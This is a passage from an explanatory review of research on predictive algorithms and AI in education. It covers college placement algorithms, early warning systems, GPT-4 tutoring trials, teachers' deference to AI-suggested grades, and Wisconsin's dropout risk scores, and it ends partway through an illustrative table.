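where a₀ and b₀ are the shares of groups A and B placed in the college-level course among students who would fail it, a₁ and b₁ are the same shares among those who would pass, and μ is the overall pass rate. If Δ is zero, equally capable students in the two groups have the same chance of placement on average. Under the test, Black students were about 15 points less likely than comparable white students to be placed in college-level maths and 21 points less likely in English. Hispanic students were behind by 14 and 13 points, and women were 13 points behind men in maths. Under the algorithm, the only clear difference left was one of 6 to 7 points against Black students in maths.

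The algorithm's figures for English were all almost zero, and the figure for Hispanic students was exactly zero with no margin of error. This is very unlikely unless the algorithm placed almost everyone in the college-level course. So the cut-off seems to have closed the English gap at this college, with little contribution from the model.

### What the colleges decided

Faculty made the most important decision, which was where to set the cut-off for the college-level course. The researchers gave each department a spreadsheet showing, for each possible cut-off, the share of students who would get in and the share of those who would pass. In the example spreadsheet, the existing English test lets in 40% of students, and 60% of them pass. Admitting students whose chance of passing, as predicted by the algorithm, is at least 45% would let in 75%, with the same pass rate. The pass rate is well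 above 45% because most of those students score well above the cut-off.

Departments chose to keep pass rates unchanged. They could have kept the number of places the same and had higher pass rates, but the same model would have admitted far fewer students. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, followed the trial for nine terms and attribute the larger gains in English mainly to the lower cut-offs that faculty chose there.

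College staff agreed to define success as a C or better, and some colleges exempted students with very high grades or test scores from the placement tests. The algorithm needed school grades, but 37% of the students had none on record. The researchers filled the gaps with an estimated value and marked the estimates in the model's data. Kopko and colleagues point out that older and immigrant students may be unable to get an official transcript, and suggest letting students report their own grades.

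The algorithm's result was sent out as the student's placement, so staff had less room to ignore it than a counsellor has to ignore a warning flag. Students still had a say, and about 81% enrolled in the course the algorithm recommended, according to Learning Collider's *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, a summary of an earlier draft.

Cost could create a gap between colleges even where the algorithm closes gaps within them. Bergman and colleagues put the extra cost at about $140 per student, with a range of $70 to $360. Larger colleges paid much less per student because so much of the expense is fixed. Much of the money went on typing in school transcripts by hand. Students saved an average of $150, but a college that teaches fewer remedial courses also loses the tuition they bring in. Kopko and colleagues doubt that the switch pays for itself for the college,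 and they report that planning took a year or longer.

### Four and a half years later

After nine terms, students placed by the algorithm were still about 2 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have completed college-level English with a C or better. In maths, the gain in completion disappeared after the first term. By the end of the nine terms, 21% of students in each group had earned a credential. Kopko and colleagues found no evidence that the algorithm had widened or narrowed any gap in course completion by race, sex or income.

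The most telling evidence comes from students for whom the algorithm and the test disagreed. Kopko and Daniels (2023) report in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges* that students whom the algorithm moved up into a college-level course were about 9 percentage points more likely to complete one than similar students whom the test had kept in remedial courses. Students whom the algorithm moved down were 5 points less likely to complete college-level maths and 7 points less likely to complete English.

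If the algorithm had been good at finding students who needed remedial help, the students it moved from college-level to remedial courses should have benefited. Kopko and colleagues conclude that students gained from getting into college-level courses, and that more accurate placement probably contributed little. Bergman and colleagues did find that the algorithm was better at predicting who would pass. Students whom only the algorithm let into a college-level course passed at rates 10 to 12 percentage points higher than students whom only the test let in. The two findings are compatible because a student's chance of passing is different from how much that student would benefit from a remedial course.

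Bergman and colleagues checked this by estimating which students would earn more credits if they started in a remedial course. Only 10% would in maths and 6% in English. Black students made up 26% of those who would benefit in English and 19% of everyone else, so abolishing remedial courses altogether would leave a small share of students with fewer credits, and in English those students would be disproportionately Black.

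### Early warning systems in American high schools

Placement software gives a student a course directly. An early warning system needs staff to do something, and its trials have had weaker results.

In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states either to use the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System in 2014–15 (37 schools) or to carry on as before (36 schools). The study covered 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school. The system flags students using simple rules on attendance, suspensions, grades and credits, rather than a predictive model. A team in each school works through seven steps, which include assigning roles, reading the data, choosing interventions and monitoring progress.

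| After one year | Schools with the system | Other schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Average grades were slightly higher in schools with the system (2.98 against 2.87), but only the reductions in absences and failures were statistically significant. These reductions are worth having, but nobody knows whether they lead to more graduations. The evidence linking them to graduation is correlational, and credits, the measure closest to graduation, didn't change.

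It is also unclear how the system achieved even this much. Schools using it didn't review data more often than the others or offer more or different interventions. Only two of them carried out the full model to a moderate or high standard, and eight stopped using it during the year, according to REL Midwest's *A rigorous impact study found the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*. Schools had trouble importing data and finding enough time, and new team members had to catch up whenever staff left. A school with high turnover and no data specialist would presumably have the most trouble, so a wider rollout could easily favour schools that already run smoothly.

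A second trial tested the obvious remedy, extra staff. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) covered 41 high schools in one southern state, all with graduation rates below 75% when they joined. Twenty got a half-time coach to build a team to address ninth-graders' attendance, behaviour and course failures. The coach and outside support cost about $44,000 per school per year, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The other schools received $5,000 a year.

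The trial found no significant effect on either of its two main outcomes, attendance and the share of course credits earned. Students in schools with a coach were less likely to be chronically absent, but the effect was small (about 0.12 SD) and appeared only after the researchers adjusted for earlier absence and students' backgrounds. The unadjusted rates were 16.5% with a coach and 16.6% without.

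One reason is that the schools without a coach already had much of the system. The state gave every school early warning data, and advice on using it had spread widely, so the trial mostly measured the effect of adding a half-time coach. Coaches also varied in how they spent that time. In *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022), 18 of the 20 coaches met the standard for examining data weekly, but only 9 met the standard for holding team meetings every two weeks and 8 for talking with parents, which is the slower work that the flags are meant to prompt.

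Schools where coaches did more had better attendance and course results, even after accounting for earlier attendance. The coaches' work may have improved these results, or coaches may have found it easier to do more in schools that were already improving. Davis and Mac Iver also looked closely at three of the strongest coaches and concluded, among other things, that building such a system may take three years, whereas each school was in the trial for two.

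### A trial that separated the list from the help

A trial in Guatemala comes closest to testing a predictive model on its own. Nearly 40% of sixth-graders there leave school before finishing ninth grade, many of them in the move from primary to lower secondary school. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, divided 4,000 public primary schools at random into four groups of 1,000:

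- The first group got a half-day of training for principals and sixth-grade teachers, with a short manual and a letter from the education minister.
- The second got the same, plus a list of the school's pupils whom a model rated most likely to drop out.
- The third got all of that, plus monthly online reminders.
- The fourth got nothing.

The model could identify 82% of the pupils who would drop out within a year. When the ministry had previously asked schools to report pupils at risk, they named fewer than 5% of those who later left, though each name meant extra paperwork. By the usual measures, the model's list of pupils at risk should have been very useful.

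Dropout fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the three treatment groups, from a base of more than a third. The effect was between 1.1 and 1.5 points in each group. The researchers found no detectable difference between the three, including from adding the list of at-risk pupils. The training seems to have caused the reduction. It told staff how to apply for scholarships and how to explain to pupils what an education is worth in wages, and it urged them to use their own judgement to concentrate on pupils at risk. Principals in all three groups reported doing so. A teacher in a small primary school may also know who is about to leave, and may have had good reason not to fill in the form.

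The programme cost less than $3 per pupil, so even a small effect came at a low cost. Pupils at higher risk gained the most, which narrows the gap within a school. The gains were concentrated among boys. Larger schools also gained more than smaller ones, and the researchers think pupils in larger schools were more likely to have a secondary school nearby.

The trial had already left out the places where the shortage of secondary schools was worst. Haimovich and colleagues restricted it to the 30% of municipalities with the most secondary schools per student and dropped the smallest schools, because persuading a child to continue does little good if there is no school to go to. Guatemala's poorest regions have one secondary school for every 400 to 500 young people of secondary age, against about one per 100 in better-off regions. A national rollout with the same training and the same list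 would therefore do least for the poorest regions.

### AI tutors and assistants for tutors

Tutoring software teaches students directly, so it depends less on a counsellor's follow-up, but it still needs devices, time and someone to keep students working. Three of the best-known trials used OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model that current models far surpass, so their effect sizes may be more out of date than the conditions that produced them.

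De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria. Students in their first year of senior secondary school practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 SD more than those of students who weren't offered the programme, a large gain for six weeks. Girls gained more than boys, and students who already had better marks gained more than weaker ones, so the programme probably narrowed the gender gap but widened the gap between stronger and weaker students.

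The comparison students had no extra lessons, so the effect is that of the chatbot combined with additional hours of English, a working computer and a teacher in the room. A school that just tells students to use a chatbot at home provides only the chatbot.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, showed that the design of an AI tool affects how much students learn. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised maths in class with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with only their usual materials. One version worked like an ordinary chatbot. The other used hints written by teachers and was instructed to guide students without giving away the answer. Students with the plain version solved 48% more in practice than those without AI, and students with the guarded version solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, students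 who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the guarded version did about as well as that group.

The harm came from a tool that anyone can open at home. The safer version took teachers' time to prepare, so schools that can spare that time will find it easier to offer. Because the trial took place in a single school, it can't show how large the resulting gap between schools would be.

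An AI assistant for human tutors more clearly reduced inequality. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomised 900 tutors who taught about 1,800 American schoolchildren from under-served communities online. About half the tutors could ask an AI for suggestions on how to respond to a student's mistake. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. The AI cost about $20 per tutor per year. Tutors who had it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, though they complained that some suggestions were wrong for the child's grade.

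If poorer schools tend to get less skilled tutors, a tool like this would narrow the gap between schools. But every child in the trial already had a tutor, and tutors are by far the most expensive part of such a programme. A school with no tutoring programme would need tutors before it could use the $20 assistant.

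## Experiments on how teachers respond to a score

The trials measured the combined effect of every step between the model and the student. Other experiments examine only the teacher's step, by giving teachers a score, a suggested grade or a label and recording what they do with it. The usual safeguard against a wrong output is a teacher who can overrule it, and some laws on AI require human oversight. If teachers leave errors uncorrected, or correct them more often for some students than for others, even a model with no bias can lead to unequal results.

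One reason a teacher might let an error stand is anchoring, the pull that a suggested number has on a person's own judgement.

### A deliberately wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark an exercise in their own subject. Each exercise had five answers, already labelled right or wrong, so the fair mark was easy to work out. Every teacher also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomized which version each teacher saw and whether the survey attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system. They measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

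| | Harsh version | Lenient version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair mark | 8 | 2 |
| Suggested mark | 5 | 5 |
| Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average distance from the fair mark, AI label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. The difference was 22% after adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, and 14% in the raw averages.

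When the suggestion was lenient, the label made no detectable difference. But the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions, so this result alone doesn't show that the direction of the error matters. A separate analysis that pooled both versions found that the AI label did significantly more damage when the suggestion was harsh.

The suggested mark may have mattered more than its label. A teacher who accepted the 5 would end up 3 points from the fair mark. When the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, nearly half of that gap remained in the harsh version and almost two-thirds in the lenient one. Goulas and colleagues interpret this as strong anchoring, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestion moved the marks. For example, some teachers may be reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10, whatever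 mark is suggested.

The extra deference to the AI appeared among teachers under 51, those with a master's or doctorate, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technical skills highly. In these groups the label added 0.44 to 0.53 points. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, science and maths teachers and those less sure of their technical skills. The margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons, including age. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou points out that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors.

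The researchers propose that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. After marking, teachers rated the grader on five qualities, and the researchers attributed about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility (the shares overlap). This part of the study is less convincing because the ratings came after the marks, so teachers may have been justifying what they had just done. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even in the harsh version, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its ability.

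If a model grades one group too harshly, human review may leave much of the harm in place. Suppose an automated grader gives a 5 to work worth an 8 when the writer is still learning the language, and grades everyone else correctly. If teachers reviewed its grades as they did in the experiment, those students' grades would still be about 1.6 points too low, compared with 3 points without review.

The experiment did not test this. Teachers knew nothing about the student, saw only one piece of work and never saw a correct suggestion. Real work comes without a list of right and wrong answers, which could make teachers rely on the AI more or judge more for themselves. They might also correct the AI more for students they know. Several respondents wrote that they allow for illness, learning difficulties or trouble at home when they mark, and that an AI can't. These allowances could protect disadvantaged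 students or favour the students the teacher knows best. According to Monash Business School, the team plans to study whether AI reduces or amplifies teachers' own biases.

### What a reviewer can add

Teachers do sometimes overrule AI. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students in a large economics course. A tool suggested feedback on essays using a rubric (a list of marking criteria), and teaching assistants chose what to keep, edit or discard. They agreed with 88% of the AI's rubric judgements and corrected the other 12%. Students who got this feedback revised their essays better than students who got feedback from humans alone, by about the difference between the 50th and the 70th percentile. The corrections show that the assistants did not accept every judgement automatically, but they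 don't show whether the assistants caught the right errors.

A person reviewing a model's score is most useful when they know something the model doesn't. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied 1,037 Georgia State University students in a trial of intensive advising. About half got specially trained advisers, whose software included a risk rating for each student. After six years, the graduation rate for these students was 7% higher than for those with ordinary advisers.

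The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of step they took, such as telling a student to correct a timetable or see an instructor. Schechtman and colleagues tested whether these choices were still related to students' later results after accounting for the information an algorithm would have had. Five of the 20 kinds were still related, compared with about one expected by chance. These five made up roughly two-thirds of all the steps advisers took. In their notes, advisers mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

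Passing the test is necessary for expert judgement but doesn't prove it, and the researchers didn't have the old risk ratings, so they couldn't see when advisers went against the ratings. The result also may not hold elsewhere, since Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial to show significant gains. Discretion can also work against disadvantaged people. Schechtman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Green and Chen, in which people followed risk scores selectively and often amplified existing biases.

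Dutch primary teachers recommend a secondary school track for each pupil, and pupils then sit a computer-marked national test. If the score points to a harder track than the teacher chose, the teacher must consider raising the recommendation but doesn't have to. A low score can't reduce it. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2025) compared pupils who just reached the score that triggers a review with pupils who fell one point short, since a one-point difference is mostly luck.

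Some pupils finish in the harder track only if a teacher recommends it. Allowing upgrades brought at least 6 more in every 100 of these pupils into that track. It also moved up at least 7 in every 100 of the pupils who end up in the easier track whatever the teacher says, and these pupils would then have to switch back. Ichino and colleagues calculate that banning upgrades would be justified only if the burden of switching were given unrealistically heavy weight.

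Upgrades also made recommendations fairer. Pupils from immigrant and poorer families had been less likely than equally capable classmates to be recommended for the harder track, and the reviews reduced that gap. The score here is an ordinary test result, not a model's prediction, but a school could apply the same rule to automated grades. A harsh AI grade could then never lower a teacher's mark, though some undeserved high marks would remain.

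### Labels and expectations

A risk flag describes the student rather than a single piece of work, and researchers worried about such labels long before schools had predictive models. For *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to bloom intellectually. They had actually picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. By the end of the school year, these pupils had gained about 4 IQ points more than their classmates, with nearly all the difference in the first two grades.

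Robert Thorndike objected that the test was unsuitable for young children, noting that one class had an average reasoning IQ of 31. *Pygmalion Reconsidered* (Elashoff and Snow, 1971) reanalysed the data, found no effect in the upper four grades and judged the evidence for the first two inconclusive. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) combined 18 such experiments and found that the effect nearly vanished when teachers had known their pupils for more than about two weeks before hearing the label. Later reviewers mostly concluded that teachers' expectations affect pupils' results, but usually not by much, and perhaps more for stigmatised groups. If Raudenbush is right, a flag shapes a teacher's view more when it arrives in the first week of term than when it arrives in spring.

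More recent experiments measure how labels affect marking, which is easier to test than a year of teaching. In *Stuck in Place?*, James Chu and colleagues worked with 832 junior high school teachers in China. Each teacher marked one essay blind, then three more that were supposedly written by one student over a term, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Accuracy and Updating* (2016). The first of these three was either strong or weak, and the other two were the same for every teacher. Some teachers saw a note on the first saying that the student had scored in the top quarter of the school on an earlier test, others saw a note saying the bottom quarter, and the rest saw no note.

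The labels changed the marks teachers gave, and bad labels had a larger effect than good ones. If the first essay after a bad label was also weak, the student's bad reputation lasted. Students could overcome the label only by contradicting it with better work right away.

Better prediction would make this problem worse. The more accurate a flag is, the more likely a flagged student's next piece of work is to be weak, which confirms the label. The student then has to overcome the reputation as well as the original difficulty. The red "high risk" flags on Wisconsin's lists are similar labels, although the Chinese teachers read a single sentence about a student they had never met.

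Some experiments find no such effect. *Exploring the Influence of Anonymity and Prior-Performance on Teacher Grading Behavior* (2023) reports no significant effect of past performance or student identity on the marks that maths teachers gave on an online platform. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 203 teachers in a Norwegian experiment marked one class's assignments under randomly assigned names and showed no significant bias by name, ethnicity or gender. Maths answers leave less room for interpretation than essays, which may explain the first result but not necessarily the second.

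Rubrics may not be enough to prevent bias once teachers have seen a label. Quinn (2022) had teachers mark identical work by a second-grader, presented as either a Black child's or a white child's, and recommends standard rubrics as a way to reduce racial bias. *A Mediocrity Trap as Symbolic Violence*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that detailed rubrics reduced bias only when markers didn't know how students had done before. When markers did know, rubrics increased the penalty for middling students. Genuine labels lowered the marks of middling students and protected high performers, while made-up labels raised the marks of low and middling students. The finding on made-up labels is hard to reconcile with the Chinese results, and the abstract gives no effect sizes. Hiding past results until the marking is finished would avoid the problem with little effort.

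### Better information for Danish teachers

Information about students can also correct a mistaken view of them. Andersen, Guul and Humlum (2019), in *Instruction Time, Information, and Student Achievement*, ran a trial in Danish schools with many bilingual pupils. For 16 weeks, fifth-graders in the treatment group had two extra lessons a week with a new language programme and took a short reading test every month. Their teachers got a class overview and a report on each pupil showing reading speed, with right answers in green and wrong ones in red.

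| Pupils | Effect on reading |
| --- | --- |
| All | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Neither parent has a college degree | +0.23 SD |
| At least one parent has a college degree | −0.04 SD |
| Neither parent has a degree, and the teacher had misjudged the pupil's reading | +0.43 SD |
| Neither parent has a degree, and the teacher had judged it correctly | +0.09 SD |

In the comparison schools, children of less-educated parents were 0.27 SD behind classmates with the same earlier scores. The gain for children of less-educated parents was nearly as large as this gap, and their behaviour also improved. The other pupils showed no clear loss.

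Teachers had ranked their pupils' reading in five bands before the trial. Andersen and colleagues compared these rankings with national test scores and found that the programme made teachers' judgements more accurate, most clearly for children of less-educated parents. Their explanation is that better-educated parents can make up for teaching pitched at the wrong level, while other children depend more on the teacher getting it right. The teachers already had access to the national test scores, so the benefit may have come from receiving a regular report that they could use at once.

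The trial can't separate the effect of the reports from that of the extra lessons, because every treated class got both. The same researchers had tried extra lessons without monthly tests the year before, and pupils of non-Western origin gained nothing, which hints that the information mattered. But those pupils were fourth-graders, and the pattern the second trial found by parents' education did not appear by origin. Reading scores were missing for 18% of comparison schools and 3% of treated ones, although the remaining groups looked similar.

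The researchers have also slightly changed their account of the mechanism. In 2019 they found no sign that teachers systematically rated any group too high or too low. In a summary, Andersen, Guul and Humlum (2022) report that the programme made teachers less likely to underestimate pupils, and that its effects were strongest for disadvantaged pupils whom teachers had underestimated.

Unlike the labels in the marking experiments, the Danish reports showed what a child could read that month. Four arrived over the term, so a teacher could see progress, and they used red to mark wrong answers rather than to rate the child. An early warning system that showed staff which assignments a student had missed would be closer to these reports than one that showed only a coloured risk band.

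### Explanations, ranks and dashboards

Many designers hope that teachers will catch more errors if the AI gives reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research panel. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, on 20 items under each of five displays. The AI was wrong on four of every 20 items.

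| Display | Tutors: wrong when the AI was wrong | Panel: wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors: correct overall | Panel: correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| AI's verdict | 66% | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 80% | 73% | 75% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65% | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 72% | 84% | 73% | 77% |

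Seeing the AI's verdict led people to make more mistakes on the items it got wrong, and written reasons made this worse. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect. No type of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and explanations increased the time tutors spent on each item from about 6 seconds to 10–12 seconds. Tutors followed the AI's wrong advice less often than the panel did, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Neither group matched the AI's 80% accuracy.

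The individual percentages are rough because each display had only four AI errors. In three of the four, the AI rejected good praise, so the people who went along with it were mostly accepting verdicts that were too harsh, as the Greek teachers did. The AI was also right on all of the first five items, which probably built trust.

Showing students how they rank can narrow the gap between strong and weak students, mainly by making the strong ones do worse. In *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, Bursztyn and Jensen studied computer-based high school courses that introduced a leaderboard. Performance fell by 24% overall. It fell by 40% among the students who had been doing best, and so were most likely to appear on the leaderboard, while weak students improved slightly. Bursztyn and Jensen attribute the drop to students avoiding attention from their classmates.

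Dashboards that show students or teachers a summary of progress have had modest effects. *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (2023) reviewed 34 results on achievement and classed 14 as negligible and 12 as small. The display itself probably contributed little to some of the larger effects. In one study, the dashboard alerted a teacher, who then helped the students. In another, the dashboard group also had teaching software, while the comparison group worked with pen and paper.

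Risk scores are more delicate to display than progress on an assignment. *Lost in Translation* (2022), an interview study on machine learning in education, warns that showing them to students, teachers or administrators can make results worse. It adds that students notice differences in how adults treat them even if they never see a score. Hiding the score from students therefore protects them only if the score doesn't change how their teachers behave.

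## Wisconsin's dropout scores: a decade of records

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran statewide for about ten years, whereas the trials of early warning systems lasted a year or two in schools that had agreed to take part. Researchers and journalists have studied Wisconsin's scores and what schools did with them. The state began a pilot in 2012, hoping to close some of the widest racial gaps in the country. Ten years later, 94% of White students graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students, according to The Markup, a news site that investigates technology.

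### How the system worked

The state built the scores from records that schools already had to send it. By 2015 it was scoring more than 225,000 students in grades six to nine, according to *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a paper by the system's designer, Jared Knowles.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists the inputs to the dropout scores. Besides attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, they include race, gender, disability, whether the student is still learning English, whether the student's family income is low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches, and whether the student has ever repeated a grade. Other inputs describe the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the share of its members who are poor or not White.

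Each year the state built a new model for every grade by combining many decision trees. It trained each model on the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. For the 2020–21 eighth-grade model, those were the students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 through 2015–16.

The margin of error around an eighth-grader's score was nearly always about 3 points. The state's cut-off was 78.5, so a score below about 75.5 meant high risk (red), one above about 81.5 meant low risk (green), and one in between meant moderate risk (yellow). About 11% of students got a red label each year and 6% a yellow one. Officials had chosen 78.5 early on to put what they considered a suitable number of students in each group.

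Staff also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. For example, a student who had missed more than 20 days in the previous year was rated high risk on attendance. These ratings covered problems a school could work on. They didn't include race, family income or the school itself, which also affected the score, so a student could be red for reasons the ratings didn't show. The department's 2015 fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, lists only these four kinds of data, and The Markup found that the state's guide for schools didn't mention race, gender or lunch status as inputs.

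Staff could see the scores only by logging in to a state website, which nobody required them to do. The state didn't use the scores to hold schools to account. The fact sheet compared a flag to a car's "check engine" light, and the guide recommended acting immediately on students marked red, then looking at those marked yellow.

### How well the scores sorted students

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 students in four year groups with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of green students did, compared with 83% of yellow students and fewer than 70% of red students. Combining these rates with the number of students in each color category suggests that about half of those who didn't graduate on time had been red. More than a third had been green, because that category was so large.

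If someone picked one graduate and one non-graduate at random, the graduate would have the higher score about 80% of the time. The designer had estimated 86%. The scores were less reliable as probabilities, because students graduated more often than their scores implied. Perdomo and colleagues consider this harmless when schools only use the scores to rank students. But the department told schools to read a score as a student's chance of graduating, and a counsellor who did so would have underestimated that chance.

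The Markup reported that when the system predicted a student wouldn't graduate, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. A student could get a red label and still be likely to graduate, because the cut-off was so high that even a perfectly calibrated model would have flagged many future graduates. Students with a true 75% chance of graduating, for example, would be labeled red, and three out of four of them would graduate. Todd Feathers, who led the investigation, said in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023) that officials had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer future dropouts.

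### Whether a red label helped

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got a red label, and one at 78.6 got a yellow label. These students hardly differ, so if the red ones graduate more often, the likely reason is the label and whatever the school did because of it. Comparing the graduation rates of all red and green students wouldn't show whether the label helped, because red students were at higher risk to begin with.

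For students within one point of the cut-off, the researchers fitted a straight line on each side:

Y = α + τD + γ(u − 78.5) + βD(u − 78.5)

Here Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, u is the score plus its margin, and D is 1 for a red label and 0 for a yellow one. The slope is γ on the yellow side and γ + β on the red side. At the cut-off, the yellow line is at α and the red line is at α + τ. The difference, τ, is the estimated effect of the label.

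| Comparison | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% interval | Students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red instead of yellow | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Yellow instead of green | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Red instead of yellow, non-White students | +1.8 points | −7.0 to +10.7 | 1,086 |
| Red instead of yellow, students with free or cheaper lunches | +2.8 points | −5.0 to +10.6 | 1,476 |

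A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the study had so few students near the cut-off that it was unlikely to detect an effect smaller than about 7 points. When the researchers included students up to two points from the cut-off, the estimate fell to 2.4 points, which was still too small to distinguish from zero.

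The comparison looks sound. Students on either side of the cut-off had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools, and there was no sign that anyone had altered scores to move students across it. But the comparison tests only the effect of a change in colour. If a school ranked students by score, or gave red and yellow students the same help, the system could have done some good without any jump in outcomes at the cut-off.

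The timing of the data could also hide an effect. The study included only districts that had logged in at least once in each year from 2018 to 2021, because earlier log-in records weren't available after a software change. But its students were in eighth grade between 2013–14 and 2016–17, when some of their schools may not have been looking at the scores yet. If so, the estimated effect would be smaller than the effect of a label that staff saw.

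The 2023 abstract says there is no evidence that the system improved graduation rates, and The Markup reported that it had no effect. The abstract of the conference version (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) says the system may have raised graduation by a single-digit percentage, but that the data can't reliably rule out no gain. The later wording better reflects the data, which fit a gain of nearly 10 points about as well as no gain. The separate estimates for non-White and poorer students are too imprecise to show whether the labels narrowed or widened any gap.

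### Who logged in

In the invented example of schools A and B, the disadvantaged school used the score less. Many people would expect the same in a real state, but Wisconsin's log-in records don't show it. About two-thirds of districts logged in each year between 2018 and 2021. Perdomo and colleagues correlated how regularly a district did so with some of its characteristics:

| District characteristic | Correlation with regular log-ins |
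| --- | --- |
| Population | +0.20 |
| Share of residents who are Black | +0.08 |
| Median household income | −0.01 |
| Graduation rate | −0.16 |

Districts with lower graduation rates were slightly more likely to log in to the system, and household income made practically no difference. These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion that the neediest districts tended to use the system most. District size had the strongest link to use, perhaps because staff in small rural districts already know their students and have less need for a score.

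Logging in is also weak evidence that a district used the scores, because one visit a year was enough to download all of them and counted for the whole district. The Markup asked districts directly. Of more than 400, 80 replied, and only 38% of those said they used the predictions. A district could also log in regularly and have nothing to offer the students it identified.

The state knew early on that the weak point was the link between the scores and interventions. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, report on an unpublished study of how middle school principals used the scores, which found that this link was weaker than it could be. They also rated the system on five qualities that help a state policy change what schools do. It did well on four, including clear guidance and legitimate authority, but badly on power, meaning money, rewards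 and penalties. They write that the policy often had just enough power to reach "the desk of a school administrator". What happened after that depended on local willingness and capacity, and staff time was the most important resource.

Clune and Knowles wanted the state to add a process like the seven-step one that later had modest results in the trial of 73 Midwestern high schools. They also found some value in the scores themselves, because the state's list of at-risk students often differed from the school's own, and each included students the other missed.

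### False alarms and places in the queue

Two findings about race seem to conflict. The Markup found that when the system predicted a student wouldn't graduate, it was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. This suggests that it flagged Black and Hispanic students too readily. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores understated students' chances of graduating, and did so more for White students than for non-White students. A school that ranked students by score would therefore prioritize White students over non-White students with the same actual risk. At an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students around 60.

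The invented numbers below show how both findings can be true. As in the real data, White students in this example graduate more often than non-White students with the same score.

| | White (1,000 students) | Non-White (1,000 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score 90, no flag | 900 students, 97% graduate | 600 students, 94% graduate |
| Score 60, flag | 60 students, 90% graduate | 250 students, 80% graduate |
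| Score 35, flag | 40 students, 80% graduate | 150 students, 60% graduate |
| Share of future graduates with a flag | 86 of 959 (9%) | 290 of 854 (34%) |
| Share of flagged students who graduate | 86 of 100 (86%) | 290 of 400 (73%) |

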